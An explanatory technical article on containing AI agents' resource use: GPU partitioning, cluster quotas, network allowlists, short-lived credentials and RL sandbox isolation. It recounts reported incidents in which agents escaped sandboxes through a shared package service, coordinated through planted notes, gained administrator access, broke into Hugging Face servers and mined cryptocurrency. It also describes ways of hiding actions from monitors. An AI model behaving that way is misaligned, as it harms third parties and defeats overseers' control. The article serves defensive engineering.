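GPUs shared by several processes use time-slicing by default. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) explains that the GPU runs one process at a time and switches between them in rotation. A ten-hour training run that shares a GPU with three equally busy jobs would take about forty hours, so it would miss a twelve-hour deadline that it would have met alone. A job normally keeps its memory while the others run, so if one has filled 70 GB of an 80 GB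 GPU, another that needs 20 GB fails.

MPS lets several processes use the GPU at once, which helps when none of them could keep it busy alone. The owner can restrict a job to a percentage of the GPU's threads, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* points out that this doesn't reserve any part of the GPU for that job. Two jobs capped at 50% each can still run on the same *streaming multiprocessors*, the GPU's blocks of arithmetic units. On fairly recent GPUs, the owner can instead give each job a fixed partition of these blocks. Other jobs can't use that partition, even when it is idle.

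Faults are the main weakness of MPS. After a fatal fault, MPS notifies every job on the affected GPU without identifying which job caused it, and accepts no new jobs there until the old ones have exited. A job that uses two GPUs can also spread the effects of a fault from one to the other. In NVIDIA's example, job A runs on GPU 0, job B on GPUs 0 and 1, and job C on GPU 1. A fault in A also brings down C, although A and C share no GPU. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* says that, with newer drivers, fixed partitions contain faults that arise in the multiprocessors, but calls this isolation partial. *Taming GPU Underutilization* judges MPS unsuitable for sharing a GPU between different users.

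NVIDIA warns that killing a job under MPS while it has unfinished GPU work can hang other jobs sharing the GPU or corrupt their results. A watchdog that enforces a deadline by simply killing the control group could therefore do more harm than the job it is stopping. The watchdog should first have MPS terminate the job's GPU work, wait for confirmation, and then kill the processes. Ordinary monitoring tools make it harder to find the job responsible because they attribute all GPU use to the MPS server.

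Recent software puts GPU memory in the same tree of control groups as ordinary memory. According to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*, a job that would exceed its hard limit gets an out-of-memory error. A job above its soft limit can continue until another job that is below its own soft limit runs short of memory, and then MPS may terminate the job above its limit. Running above the soft limit is therefore risky for a long training run that rarely saves its parameters.

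A GPU memory limit on Docker's parent group may not apply to a container, because Docker creates a new group for the container with no GPU memory limit. The container then reports the full GPU as available. On older Linux kernels, NVIDIA's fallback doesn't nest limits, so a limit on the parent doesn't restrict children that have their own limits. An owner who expects the fallback to work like the memory limit in the 30-sandbox example could promise the same GPU memory many times.

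MIG divides a GPU's hardware into instances. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so a job that saturates its own memory bandwidth should not reduce its neighbours'. An administrator can split one GB200, a recent GPU, into two instances of 93 GB, four of 46 GB or seven of 23 GB. The seven small instances provide 161 GB in total, compared with 186 GB for the two large ones, and a job that needs 30 GB won't fit in a 23 GB instance even if the other six are idle.

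The divisions are also coarse. On the older A100, the smallest unit of computation is one of seven clusters of multiprocessors, according to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026). *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that a new instance may not fit even when there is enough free space in total, because instances can start only at certain positions. An administrator can rearrange instances only when they are idle, so one stuck job can prevent the administrator from merging seven small daytime instances into one large instance for training at night.

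Isolation inside the GPU doesn't cover its connection to the host, which all the instances share. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler* warns that a job moving a lot of data across this link can slow the others down. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) imitated a two-way MIG split on a recent GPU without switching MIG on, and the two halves did not perform independently. The imitation lacked MIG's hardware barriers, so the result is weak evidence of how much jobs interfere under MIG itself, but it does show that dividing the multiprocessors between two jobs isn't enough to make their speeds independent. An owner who needs predictable timing should run the real jobs side by side and compare them with each job running alone.

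### Quotas, deadlines and preemption across a cluster

When jobs spread over many machines, no single kernel tracks their total resource use, so a *cluster scheduler* controls which jobs run, where and for how long. Slurm is common on research clusters, and many companies use Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines. Both rely on control groups to enforce limits on each machine. In Slurm, an administrator must switch this enforcement on, and a Kubernetes container without a memory limit can use all the memory available on its machine.

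Kubernetes distinguishes between a *request*, which it uses to choose a machine, and a *limit*, which the machine enforces. A machine with 240 GB of memory available can accept 120 containers that request 2 GB each, even if each has a limit of 8 GB and the limits add up to 960 GB. An owner who wants reserved memory has to set the request and the limit to the same value. Kubernetes is stricter with GPUs, assigning each whole device to one container at a time unless the administrator has set up one of the sharing methods above.

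A *quota* caps the resources a team's jobs may hold at one time. Kubernetes can refuse any new container that would take the team over its limit for processors, memory, GPUs or number of containers. An agent that keeps requesting sandboxes is then refused, wherever in the cluster it tries to run them. But the quota doesn't cap total use over time, so a team with a quota of 64 GPUs can still use 4,032 accelerator-hours over a 63-hour weekend.

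Slurm can also cap the total accelerator-hours a team uses. With a budget of 1,000 accelerator-hours, the 64 GPUs would reach the cap in less than 16 hours. Depending on its settings, Slurm either kills the team's running jobs when they reach the cap or doesn't start any job whose requested time would exceed the remaining budget. The second policy avoids losing work but may block a job whose owner asked for far more time than it needed.

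Both schedulers can enforce a deadline from outside the job. By default, they send the program a warning and kill it about 30 seconds later if it is still running. On 64 accelerators at $3 an hour each, those 30 seconds cost $1.60. If a training run needs five minutes to save its parameters, its operator should either have it save them regularly or set the scheduler to send the warning earlier.

Automatic restarts can make a deadline much less effective. Kubernetes can apply a single deadline to all the retries of one job. But if a timer creates a new job every hour and each may run for six hours, up to six jobs can run at once, and the series has no end date. In Slurm, a job that returns to the queue gets its full time limit again when it restarts.

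*Preemption* lets the scheduler stop a low-priority job to make room for a more important one, so a stuck experiment can't keep an urgent run waiting. But if nothing more important arrives, as may happen on a quiet weekend, the stuck experiment keeps all 64 GPUs. If the scheduler restarts preempted jobs, the experiment also resumes as soon as the urgent run finishes. Only a cap on total accelerator-hours, counted across restarts, would end it.

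## Separating networks, credentials and shared services

A scheduler's total covers only the jobs the scheduler started. It misses any machines a job rents elsewhere, like the five behind the $6,531 cloud bill. A job can also overload a service it shares with other jobs, such as a server that supplies software packages, without coming near any limit on its own machine.

To prevent both, the owner has to control which other systems a job can reach, which credentials it uses and how many requests it can make.

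### Closing the network by default

The safest starting point is a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to a short list of permitted destinations. If the owner forgets to list a destination the agent needs, the connection fails and someone adds it. A list of forbidden destinations is riskier, because the agent can still reach any cloud provider the owner forgot to include.

A coding agent may need only four destinations: the model, a package server, the code repository, and a log server. Programs automatically contact a lookup service to find the network addresses of these destinations, so owners easily forget that the service is a destination too. Owners can configure it to answer only for the four permitted names, or write the four addresses into the sandbox and block all lookups.

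Like any hard limit, the firewall has to sit outside the sandbox. It also has to cover internal addresses, because an agent that can't reach the internet but can reach the company's other machines may be able to use their processors or find one that has an internet connection.

Separate networks for training, evaluation and production keep each network's list of allowed destinations short. Suppose training jobs need 3 destinations, evaluations need 5 and production services need 40, with no overlap. On a single network with one list, every job could reach all 48. Separation also prevents heavy traffic from an evaluation from slowing down the products that customers use. But if all three networks use the same package server or login service, a problem in one can still spread to the others through it.

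### What a permitted destination can do

A firewall checks where a connection goes, but not what the destination does afterwards. If an agent can contact system B, and B will contact system C on request, the agent can reach C through B even though C isn't on the firewall's allowlist. Anthropic's proxy had a related weakness, since data could leave through a destination that the proxy was supposed to allow.

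A permitted destination can also use resources on the agent's behalf. Many code-hosting services automatically test every change on their own machines and charge for the time. A coding agent limited to 2 cores could submit 100 changes and start 100 test runs there, through a destination it needs for its work. Before adding a destination to the list, the owner should find out what an agent could make it store, start, buy or contact.

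OpenAI's experience suggests that services often give more access than their owners intend. After the incident described below, OpenAI removed some of its research environment's external links but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had agents search for flaws. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg's coverage, quotes OpenAI's finding that nearly all of these services had flaws that gave the agents limited internet access. Keeping more links would probably have given the agents more access.

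The owner can limit the damage by making each service do less. A package server, for example, only has to hand out files. If a separate program downloads new packages and copies them onto the server, the server needs no internet connection, and jobs need no permission to write to it. An agent that took over such a server would still have no direct access to the internet. But a package is unavailable until someone adds it, so an agent that needs a missing one may waste hours trying to get it.

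### Credentials and request limits for each job

If 1,000 jobs share a credential, the package server's log shows them all as one user. The server's owner can't tell which job is sending too many requests, or revoke that job's access without cutting off the other 999. Giving each job its own credential solves both problems.

Each credential should also expire quickly. If it lasts an hour and a program outside the sandbox renews it for as long as the job is supposed to run, a copy stolen at a random moment works for half an hour on average, compared with six months for a one-year credential. The job must not be able to renew the credential itself, or the expiry date has no effect.

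Separate credentials also let the server limit each job's requests. One common rule gives a job an allowance of up to *b* requests, which refills at *r* requests per second. In *t* seconds, the job can make at most

*b* + *r* × *t*

requests. With *b* = 300 and *r* = 1, an agent can install 300 packages at once without waiting, but can make no more than 21,900 requests in six hours. A loop that sent 2,000 requests a second without a limit would make 43.2 million.

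Jobs that stay within these limits can still overload the server together. If it handles 2,000 requests a second and all 1,000 jobs use their initial allowance at once, they create 300,000 requests, which take at least two and a half minutes to process. The server therefore also needs a limit on total traffic, or the owner can stagger the jobs' starting times. Any sub-agents should share the allowance of the job that started them.

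### A thousand jobs and one package server

Suppose 1,000 jobs depend on one package server with no request limits. If one job sends so many requests that the server stops responding, all 1,000 jobs stop. Only 50 would stop if the owner had divided the jobs into 20 groups of 50, each with its own server.

Dividing the jobs doesn't make a flood less likely. If each job independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one on a given day, the chance of at least one flood is about 63% whether or not the jobs are divided. But if a flood puts a server out of action for the rest of the day, dividing the jobs reduces the average number stopped each day from 632 to 49, and the chance that all 1,000 stop on the same day becomes negligible.

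Smaller servers are easier to overload, though. If the owner replaces one server that handles 2,000 requests a second with 20 that handle 100 each, a loop that sends 150 a second will stop a small server but wouldn't have stopped the large one. Request limits for each job solve this problem, so the two measures work best together.

The benefit also depends on which jobs share a group. Suppose a bug makes all 200 jobs in a training run flood their servers. The bug stops only that run if its jobs have four groups to themselves, but it stops all 1,000 jobs if the owner has spread the run evenly over all 20 groups to balance the load. The groups must not share a disk or login service either, because its failure would stop them all.

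### How OpenAI's agents used a shared package service

In OpenAI's research environment, each run had its own isolated containers, and the evaluations involved in the 2026 incident had no direct internet access. Agents could still install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted. The service had internet access so that it could download packages. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many training and evaluation jobs shared the same credential for the service by design.

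The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had a task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. The shared credential already let them write to the service, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

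By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time, but according to OpenAI, the people who led the response in July did not understand its significance. On 26 June, agents in the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring alert went off the next day, but nobody stopped the run in response. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable.

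Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* for acting only when the agents' traffic crashed the service. Green also describes the service as the agents' only permitted route out. That was true of the most restricted jobs, but OpenAI let some others read websites through a separate cache.

Request limits might have prevented the outage, but the crash finally prompted OpenAI to take the service offline. A server that slows down an overactive job without reporting it could hide a problem that a crash would have exposed, so it should raise an alert whenever a job keeps reaching its limit.

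On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known weaknesses and restricted the requests agents could make. The service still connected jobs to one another and to the internet. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again leaving notes and reaching the internet through the service.

The 9 July incident shows the limits of a firewall most clearly. An agent that had gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls had to let it contact.

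The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data sets, because they thought it might hold solutions to their tasks. They found credentials that the site's users had accidentally made public, including 14 that allowed changes to the users' projects. Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. If the exposed credentials had expired within an hour, they would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them.

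Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and began to contain it. That was 23 days after the first alert and almost eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the package service. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The separation between research and production may partly explain this, but the agents were looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks and may have had little reason to target the products.

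OpenAI later reviewed its models' activity more widely and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Stronger segmentation would have made the incident harder to start. Jobs with read-only access to the package service could not have used it for notes in the way they first did. With separate servers for small groups, each agent could have exchanged information with fewer others. These measures might not have prevented the incident, because the agents kept finding new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the old ones. Cutting off the package service's internet access would probably have made the biggest difference, since agents used that connection to get out in both May and July.

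### The controls OpenAI adopted

Under controls OpenAI announced in August, its research clusters may send traffic only to a short list of approved destinations. The restrictions are meant to cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet directly or indirectly, and those that need web pages must use a service that supplies stored copies. Other jobs can use that service to fetch live pages only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval.

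Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these rules, and OpenAI has added controls to stop jobs from changing their own network boundaries. Approved connections now also go through checks for intrusions, data leaks and unusual traffic volumes. The volume check is the most relevant to resource use because it can catch an agent flooding systems it is allowed to contact.

OpenAI also now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, with network restrictions at both the sandbox and the cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that jobs can still reach. It has removed some shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permissions that users and programs hold all the time. On 18 August, OpenAI described its aim as making sure that breaking into one job or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

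Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently has a 1% chance of failing during a run, both fail in 0.01% of runs. But even when both layers work perfectly, they let through traffic to approved services. If one of those services has an unintended route to the internet, the second layer adds no protection. Replacing risky services may therefore matter as much as adding firewalls.

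### The September escape and what followed

On 20 September, another agent, a model in training, got out while working on an information-search task without internet access. A badly configured address-lookup service gave it a limited connection, which it used to query a public chatbot. The chatbot ran on another organisation's computers, so none of OpenAI's limits covered the computing power the agent was using.

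Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, takes the escape as a sign that the August measures were insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the problem.

Monitoring worked better than it had in June. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That extra time was much shorter than the week for which agents continued after the June alert, but well over the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rules gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

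The pause in training lasted 11 days, until 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new offline environments. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of the web during training. An agent can't use a stored page to rent a machine or flood someone else's website. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it has better safeguards. Anthropic had cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

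Even these environments are not completely isolated, because OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its tests. It had teams of its strongest models search for weaknesses, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Besides the flaws in supporting services, the models found ways to escape from small virtual machines and to send hidden signals between separate machines. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of gVisor, Kata Containers, Docker's underlying software and the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for the hidden signals.

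OpenAI reports that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to discover unknown flaws. The first claim depends on the monitors being reliable. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

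In the search, capable agents found flaws in more than one kind of barrier, which gives owners good reason to have several barriers and not to treat any list of permitted services as final. OpenAI still relies on containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, names sandboxed environments as the main protection during research, before models go into internal or public use.

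### Permissions that end with the subtask

Even when a job needs a service, the owner can limit how long the job may use it. A coding agent might need the package server for only the first ten minutes of a six-hour run, yet its credential usually works for all six hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase to mean permission that remains after the reason for it has gone, and presents PORTICO, a system that revokes such permission.

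PORTICO is a program between the agent and its tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, what it may never use and which events end a temporary permission. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two connected parts of a program. It proceeds as follows:

1. The agent can initially use the first part's file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
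2. The agent tries to read some notes about packaging. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent requests access to the second part's file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues *handles*, references that are valid only for this task, this file, particular actions and the current grant.
4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO withdraws the handles and removes them from the tools that the agent can see.
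6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The agent may still remember the file's name, but the name alone gives it no access. If *c* is the first turn after PORTICO has registered the end of a subtask, and *V*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*, then a temporary permission α must satisfy

α ∉ *V*ₜ for every *t* ≥ *c*

The agent can't extend or reopen a permission by claiming it needs more time. PORTICO acts only on events from sources it trusts, such as a test it started itself or a decision by an authenticated person. To use the file again, the agent needs a new grant with new handles.

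Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same turns but never withdrew them. Before the permissions were due to end, both versions made the same decisions and completed the tasks equally well. Afterwards, PORTICO blocked all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed them all. In another test, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes that relied on expired permissions, and the other version allowed them. Tests with changes to a code repository and outgoing network traffic showed the same difference between the versions.

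These results show that withdrawal works when every action goes through PORTICO. The perfect contrast is unsurprising, because a system that never withdraws permissions will allow their reuse. The experiments don't show how often agents would misuse old permissions in ordinary work. Most of the tasks were small, specially built examples, and the main experiments used only one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

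In another comparison, on four tasks, Santos-Grueiro kept PORTICO's rules but showed the agent a broad set of possible actions, including many it couldn't currently perform. No forbidden action succeeded, but refused attempts rose from 67 to 84. Each refused attempt takes another round with the model, so hiding unavailable actions can save tokens as well as reduce risk.

PORTICO's protection depends on the contract. A contract that allows too little prevents the agent from finishing its work, and PORTICO will grant any access that the contract wrongly allows. The design also assumes that the agent can't escape from its sandbox or reach tools by another route, so PORTICO can't replace the network controls. It would not have stopped agents from exploiting a flaw in OpenAI's package service while they had legitimate access to the service, although it could have shortened the time they had to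 try.

Shorter permissions also make a shared service harder to overload, because fewer jobs can use it at once. If 1,000 six-hour jobs start at even intervals over six hours and each may use the package server for ten minutes, only about 28 can reach it at any moment. If they all start together, all 1,000 can reach it for the first ten minutes, so the server still needs request limits. Ending a permission, like ending a run, doesn't switch off machines that the agent has already rented.

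## Isolating reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement learning tests permissions and limits much more severely than running a single agent does. A training run can have thousands of rollouts in progress, each executing code that the model has just written and nobody has read. If the model breaks a limit by accident and earns a high score, training can also make it do so more often.

A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation*, works by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

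*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The program makes an attempt's actions more likely if *A*, the attempt's *advantage*, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a task has no solution within the rules, so every honest attempt gets a reward of 0. If all eight attempts in a group are honest, the model learns nothing from them because their rewards are equal. If one attempt gets a reward of 1 by breaking a limit, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and that attempt's advantage is about 2.6. On a task that half the attempts solve, a success has an advantage of only 1. A single violation can therefore be reinforced more than twice as strongly as an ordinary success, which may partly explain why out-of-bounds probing increased during OpenAI's training run.

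### How ROCK runs its sandboxes

*Let It Flow* describes three main parts of ROCK, the system that supplied the sandboxes for ROME's training at Alibaba. Admin, a central program, decides whether to accept each request for a sandbox (*admission control*) and divides resources across the cluster. A Worker on every machine runs the sandboxes and manages the local hardware. Rocklet, a lightweight proxy, connects the training software to the sandboxes. Each task gets its own sandbox with its own network policy.

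When a coding task starts, the training software requests a sandbox from Admin, and a Worker with enough room creates it. Another proxy forwards the agent's requests from the sandbox to the accelerators that run the model. When the attempt ends, the training software stops the sandbox, and ROCK reclaims its processors and memory for the next one. ROCK can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

Rollouts use most of the resources in this kind of training. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which rollouts often made up about 70% of the total cost, and execution in the sandboxes alone could take more than 15% of the training time. Most rollouts finish quickly, but a few continue until the conversation reaches its maximum length, and accelerators may sit idle while the training program waits for those few. A stuck rollout can therefore waste far more resources than its own sandbox uses.

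Other companies run similar systems on a larger scale. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe one that runs about 380,000 sandboxes at once on nearly 160 machines. A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes.

Developers isolate reinforcement-learning runs in different ways. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a training run that gave each task its own small virtual machine and created more than 100,000 of them in total. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues use containers that share the host's kernel, but don't claim that this protects against a malicious neighbour. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a crashed kernel takes down only part of the machine. This helped when one agent crashed a kernel by searching every file it could find.

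A sandbox's compatibility with the software it runs can matter as much as the strength of its isolation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox service that at first used only gVisor. A growing number of complicated tasks ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs, so the service now runs those tasks in small virtual machines. In reinforcement learning, a sandbox bug can look like a failure by the model, and training then discourages actions that may have been correct.

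A sandbox's network policy also needs something to enforce it. In a check at Amazon, all six sandboxes with a label meant to block outgoing traffic could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the blocking rules. The software now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME is a fairly small model by current standards. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. *Let It Flow*, first published in December 2025, describes the mining in a section on safety data.

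The team's measurements of training progress showed no sign of a problem before the firewall raised its alerts. The firewall flagged traffic that looked like mining and apparent attempts to reach machines on the internal network. The team suspected an ordinary security problem until it used timestamps to match the traffic to particular training episodes. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

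The mining took accelerator time away from training and raised its cost. The agent had also opened the unauthorised outside connection mentioned earlier.

The team grouped the unsafe behavior it found by whether it concerned security, obedience to limits or honesty. It then built tasks with hidden security traps, along with example safe solutions for the model to learn from. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the model's restrictions, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered requests for comment.

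The published account leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the scale of the problem, including the amount of computing power diverted, the duration of the mining and the number of episodes. The team analysed its logs statistically, but the account lists categories without counts. It doesn't explain how code from a sandbox could use the accelerators, or what rewards the mining episodes received. It also includes no controlled comparison, such as the same tasks run with a version of the model from before reinforcement learning.

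It is slightly uncertain which model did the mining. The account refers to reinforcement learning, but it appears in a part of the paper about producing training data. Other models, including Claude and a larger Qwen model, generated some of ROME's training examples. If one of them did the mining, ROME's own training can't have caused it.

### Competing explanations for the mining

*Let It Flow* calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two different explanations. An instrumental act helps the agent achieve its goal, while a side effect is incidental and may not help.

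Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with the theory that powerful systems will seek similar means whatever their goals. That theory explains the mining only if the agent had some use for the proceeds. Cryptocurrency usually can't help a coding agent pass a test, and mining leaves less computing power for the task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to get a higher reward, but the team published no reward data that would support this.

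The side-effect explanation requires fewer assumptions. If the agent happened to mine during a successful attempt, the training program may have reinforced the mining along with the useful actions. But these accidental effects should roughly cancel out. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so each success scores 0.75 above the group's mean and each failure 0.25 below it. If mining is equally likely in every attempt, the average effect on mining is proportional to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25, which is zero. Chance could still strengthen the habit for a while, but it would grow steadily only if mining were more common in successful attempts. ROME's training used a different method, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

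The model may also have imitated something in its training data, as Live Science suggests. It had learned from code in about a million public repositories, some of which probably contained mining software. Even rare imitation can cause repeated alerts over many rollouts. If one rollout in 100,000 started a miner, a million rollouts would include about ten cases, even if mining never affected the reward.

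The logs show the model starting the tool calls, which makes an ordinary intruder unlikely, but an outsider could have caused those calls by planting instructions in a file or software package that the agent read. The team says only that the task prompts didn't request mining, and an agent reads much more than its prompt. The team itself later planted malicious files in code repositories to create safety tests.

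A statement posted on X in March 2026 in the team's name gives another explanation. It says that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the model misunderstood a security exercise and wasn't seeking resources. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the paper. It says everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox, whereas the paper describes behavior outside the intended sandbox and a connection to an outside address. It also covers only one task, while the firewall's alerts recurred over several runs.

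There is good evidence that a model's tool calls caused the mining, but only weak evidence about why. The team could learn more by running the same tasks with versions of the model saved at different stages of training. If mining became more common as training progressed, and attempts with mining scored higher than other attempts at the same task, that would support the instrumental explanation. A constant rate from the start would point to imitation, and mining only in security tasks would support the statement on X.

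### Keeping training accelerators out of reach

An owner can make this kind of mining much harder, without knowing its cause, by keeping the model's code and the training accelerators on separate networks. At DeepSeek, trusted GPU servers run the training software, and other machines run the model's code. The only permitted path between the two networks is a gateway that handles requests such as creating a sandbox or running a command. *InfiX-V1* also describes separate network domains for sandboxes and accelerators. Code in such a sandbox can't directly access the training accelerators, although it could still mine slowly on ordinary processors.

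Some tasks do need an accelerator, such as learning to write faster GPU programs. DeepSeek runs these tasks in separate GPU containers, sometimes giving each container one partition of a GPU. The training program can't use this hardware at the same time. Another disadvantage is that every rollout depends on the gateway. DeepSeek runs several copies of it and stores no information about individual sandboxes in them, so another copy can take over if one fails.

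Separate networks don't limit how much a rollout uses the model. An agent in a loop can keep the accelerators busy with ordinary requests for text sent through the permitted path. Every request passes through ROCK's model proxy, so the proxy would be a good place to count each rollout's tokens and refuse further requests once the rollout reaches a limit.

The sandboxes also need to be cut off from outside networks. Anthropic believes that cybersecurity incidents involving its models would not have occurred if the models' environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But isolation can make legitimate tasks fail, so task owners have to check them again with the restrictions in place.

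### Limits on each rollout and on the whole run

Even with a limit on each rollout, a run can use a very large amount of processor time in total. An average run at Amazon created about 26,000 sandboxes. If each had two processors and a three-hour limit, the run could use 156,000 processor-hours. If they all lasted 17.4 minutes, the median for DeepSeek's containers, it would use about 15,000. The run therefore also needs a limit on its total use, because it could otherwise use ten times as much as expected while every rollout stayed within its own limit.

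A time limit can stop rollouts that are still making progress as well as stuck ones. More than 1% of DeepSeek's containers lasted over three hours, so a three-hour limit would have stopped them. If the hardest tasks take longest, the limit would remove successes on those tasks, and the model would learn mainly from easier ones.

*Orchard* (2026) describes a training system with time limits on each stage of a rollout, including creating the sandbox, running the model and calculating the reward. If a sandbox crashes because it ran out of resources, the system automatically gives the next attempt more processors and memory. This can help a task whose original limit was too low, but it also lets a program with a memory leak use more memory. If the limit started at 8 GB and doubled with each retry, the third retry would get 64 GB. An owner who wants this feature should set a maximum that no retry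 can exceed.

A limit on the total number of sandboxes also has to cover every way of creating them. Amazon's optional pool of ready-made sandboxes had a cap, but workers could create sandboxes directly when the pool returned certain errors. In one experiment, 4.3% of gradings bypassed the cap this way. The system also had no shared budget across training jobs, so several jobs could overload the cluster even if each stayed within its own limits.

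DeepSeek avoids part of this problem by nesting its quotas, as control groups nest their limits. Agents may have permission to create smaller projects, but these get only a share of the parent project's quota. As a final check, each machine rejects any new sandbox it lacks room for.

A tight cap on the number of sandboxes can leave more expensive GPUs idle. In the same Amazon experiment, the pool held at most 32 sandboxes, and about half of the gradings had to wait for a new one, typically for 39 seconds. Waiting for grading sandboxes took up 13.3% of the training program's time on the measured path, compared with 4.5–6.8% when the system had no pool and created a new sandbox for each grading. Sandboxes cost at most 4% as much as the GPUs, so running fewer of them while the GPUs wait usually saves less money than it wastes.

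Owners also have to decide what happens to rollouts when training stops. DeepSeek runs the agent's loop outside the GPU job so that an interruption doesn't destroy hours of work, but this means that ending the job no longer ends its rollouts. The training software has to pause the sandboxes separately, and DeepSeek uses time limits on idle sandboxes to reclaim any that the software fails to pause. An idle limit doesn't stop an agent that keeps running commands, so each rollout still needs a limit on its total time.

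Captured output needs a limit too. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a command that printed text without end, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of it. A quota on the sandbox's own disk would not have helped if the platform stored the output elsewhere.

### Removing tasks that cannot be solved

ROME's developers and Amazon run a known solution to each task before training to find impossible tasks. Amazon also submits an empty answer, which should fail. Its check rejected two tasks from a widely used set of programming problems because the empty answer passed. The check takes 60–140 sandbox-hours per 1,000 tasks.

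Yan and colleagues tested 500 known solutions and found that 15 passed under some conditions and failed under others. For 11 of those, the result changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Owners should therefore run the check with the same network rules, memory and time limits as the rollouts. The check's own limits can also make its results misleading. In one test of 280 tasks, nine got no result because their sandboxes took more than two minutes to become ready.

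Removing tasks also changes what the model learns. Yan and colleagues compared six pairs of training runs. One run in each pair used a new grading system and the task check, which removed three training tasks. On 112 tasks that the model had not trained on, these runs succeeded 2.33 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22). Several things changed together, so the task check may not have caused the difference.

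Keeping some impossible tasks in training may also help, because users will sometimes give the finished model a task with no solution, and a model trained only on solvable tasks may not learn when to stop. Developers could give a small reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The report should earn nothing on a solvable task, or the model could gain reward by giving up. If the model estimates that a task is solvable with probability *q* and that it would then succeed with probability *s*, trying earns *qs* on average and giving up earns (1 − *q*)*b*, where *b* is the reward for a correct report. With *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, giving up is better when *q* is below two-thirds. Even a small reward could therefore make the model abandon difficult tasks that probably have a solution.

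### Rewards for rollouts that broke a limit

If a rollout breaks a limit and still solves the task, giving it a reward of 0 removes the incentive to break the limit. On the earlier impossible task, all eight rewards would then be 0, and training would not reinforce the violation. On a task that other attempts solve within the limits, the violation would score below average, so training would discourage it.

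This works only when the owner detects the violation. Suppose a successful violation earns 1 if nobody notices it and −*c* if somebody does, and the probability of detection is *d*. Its average reward is

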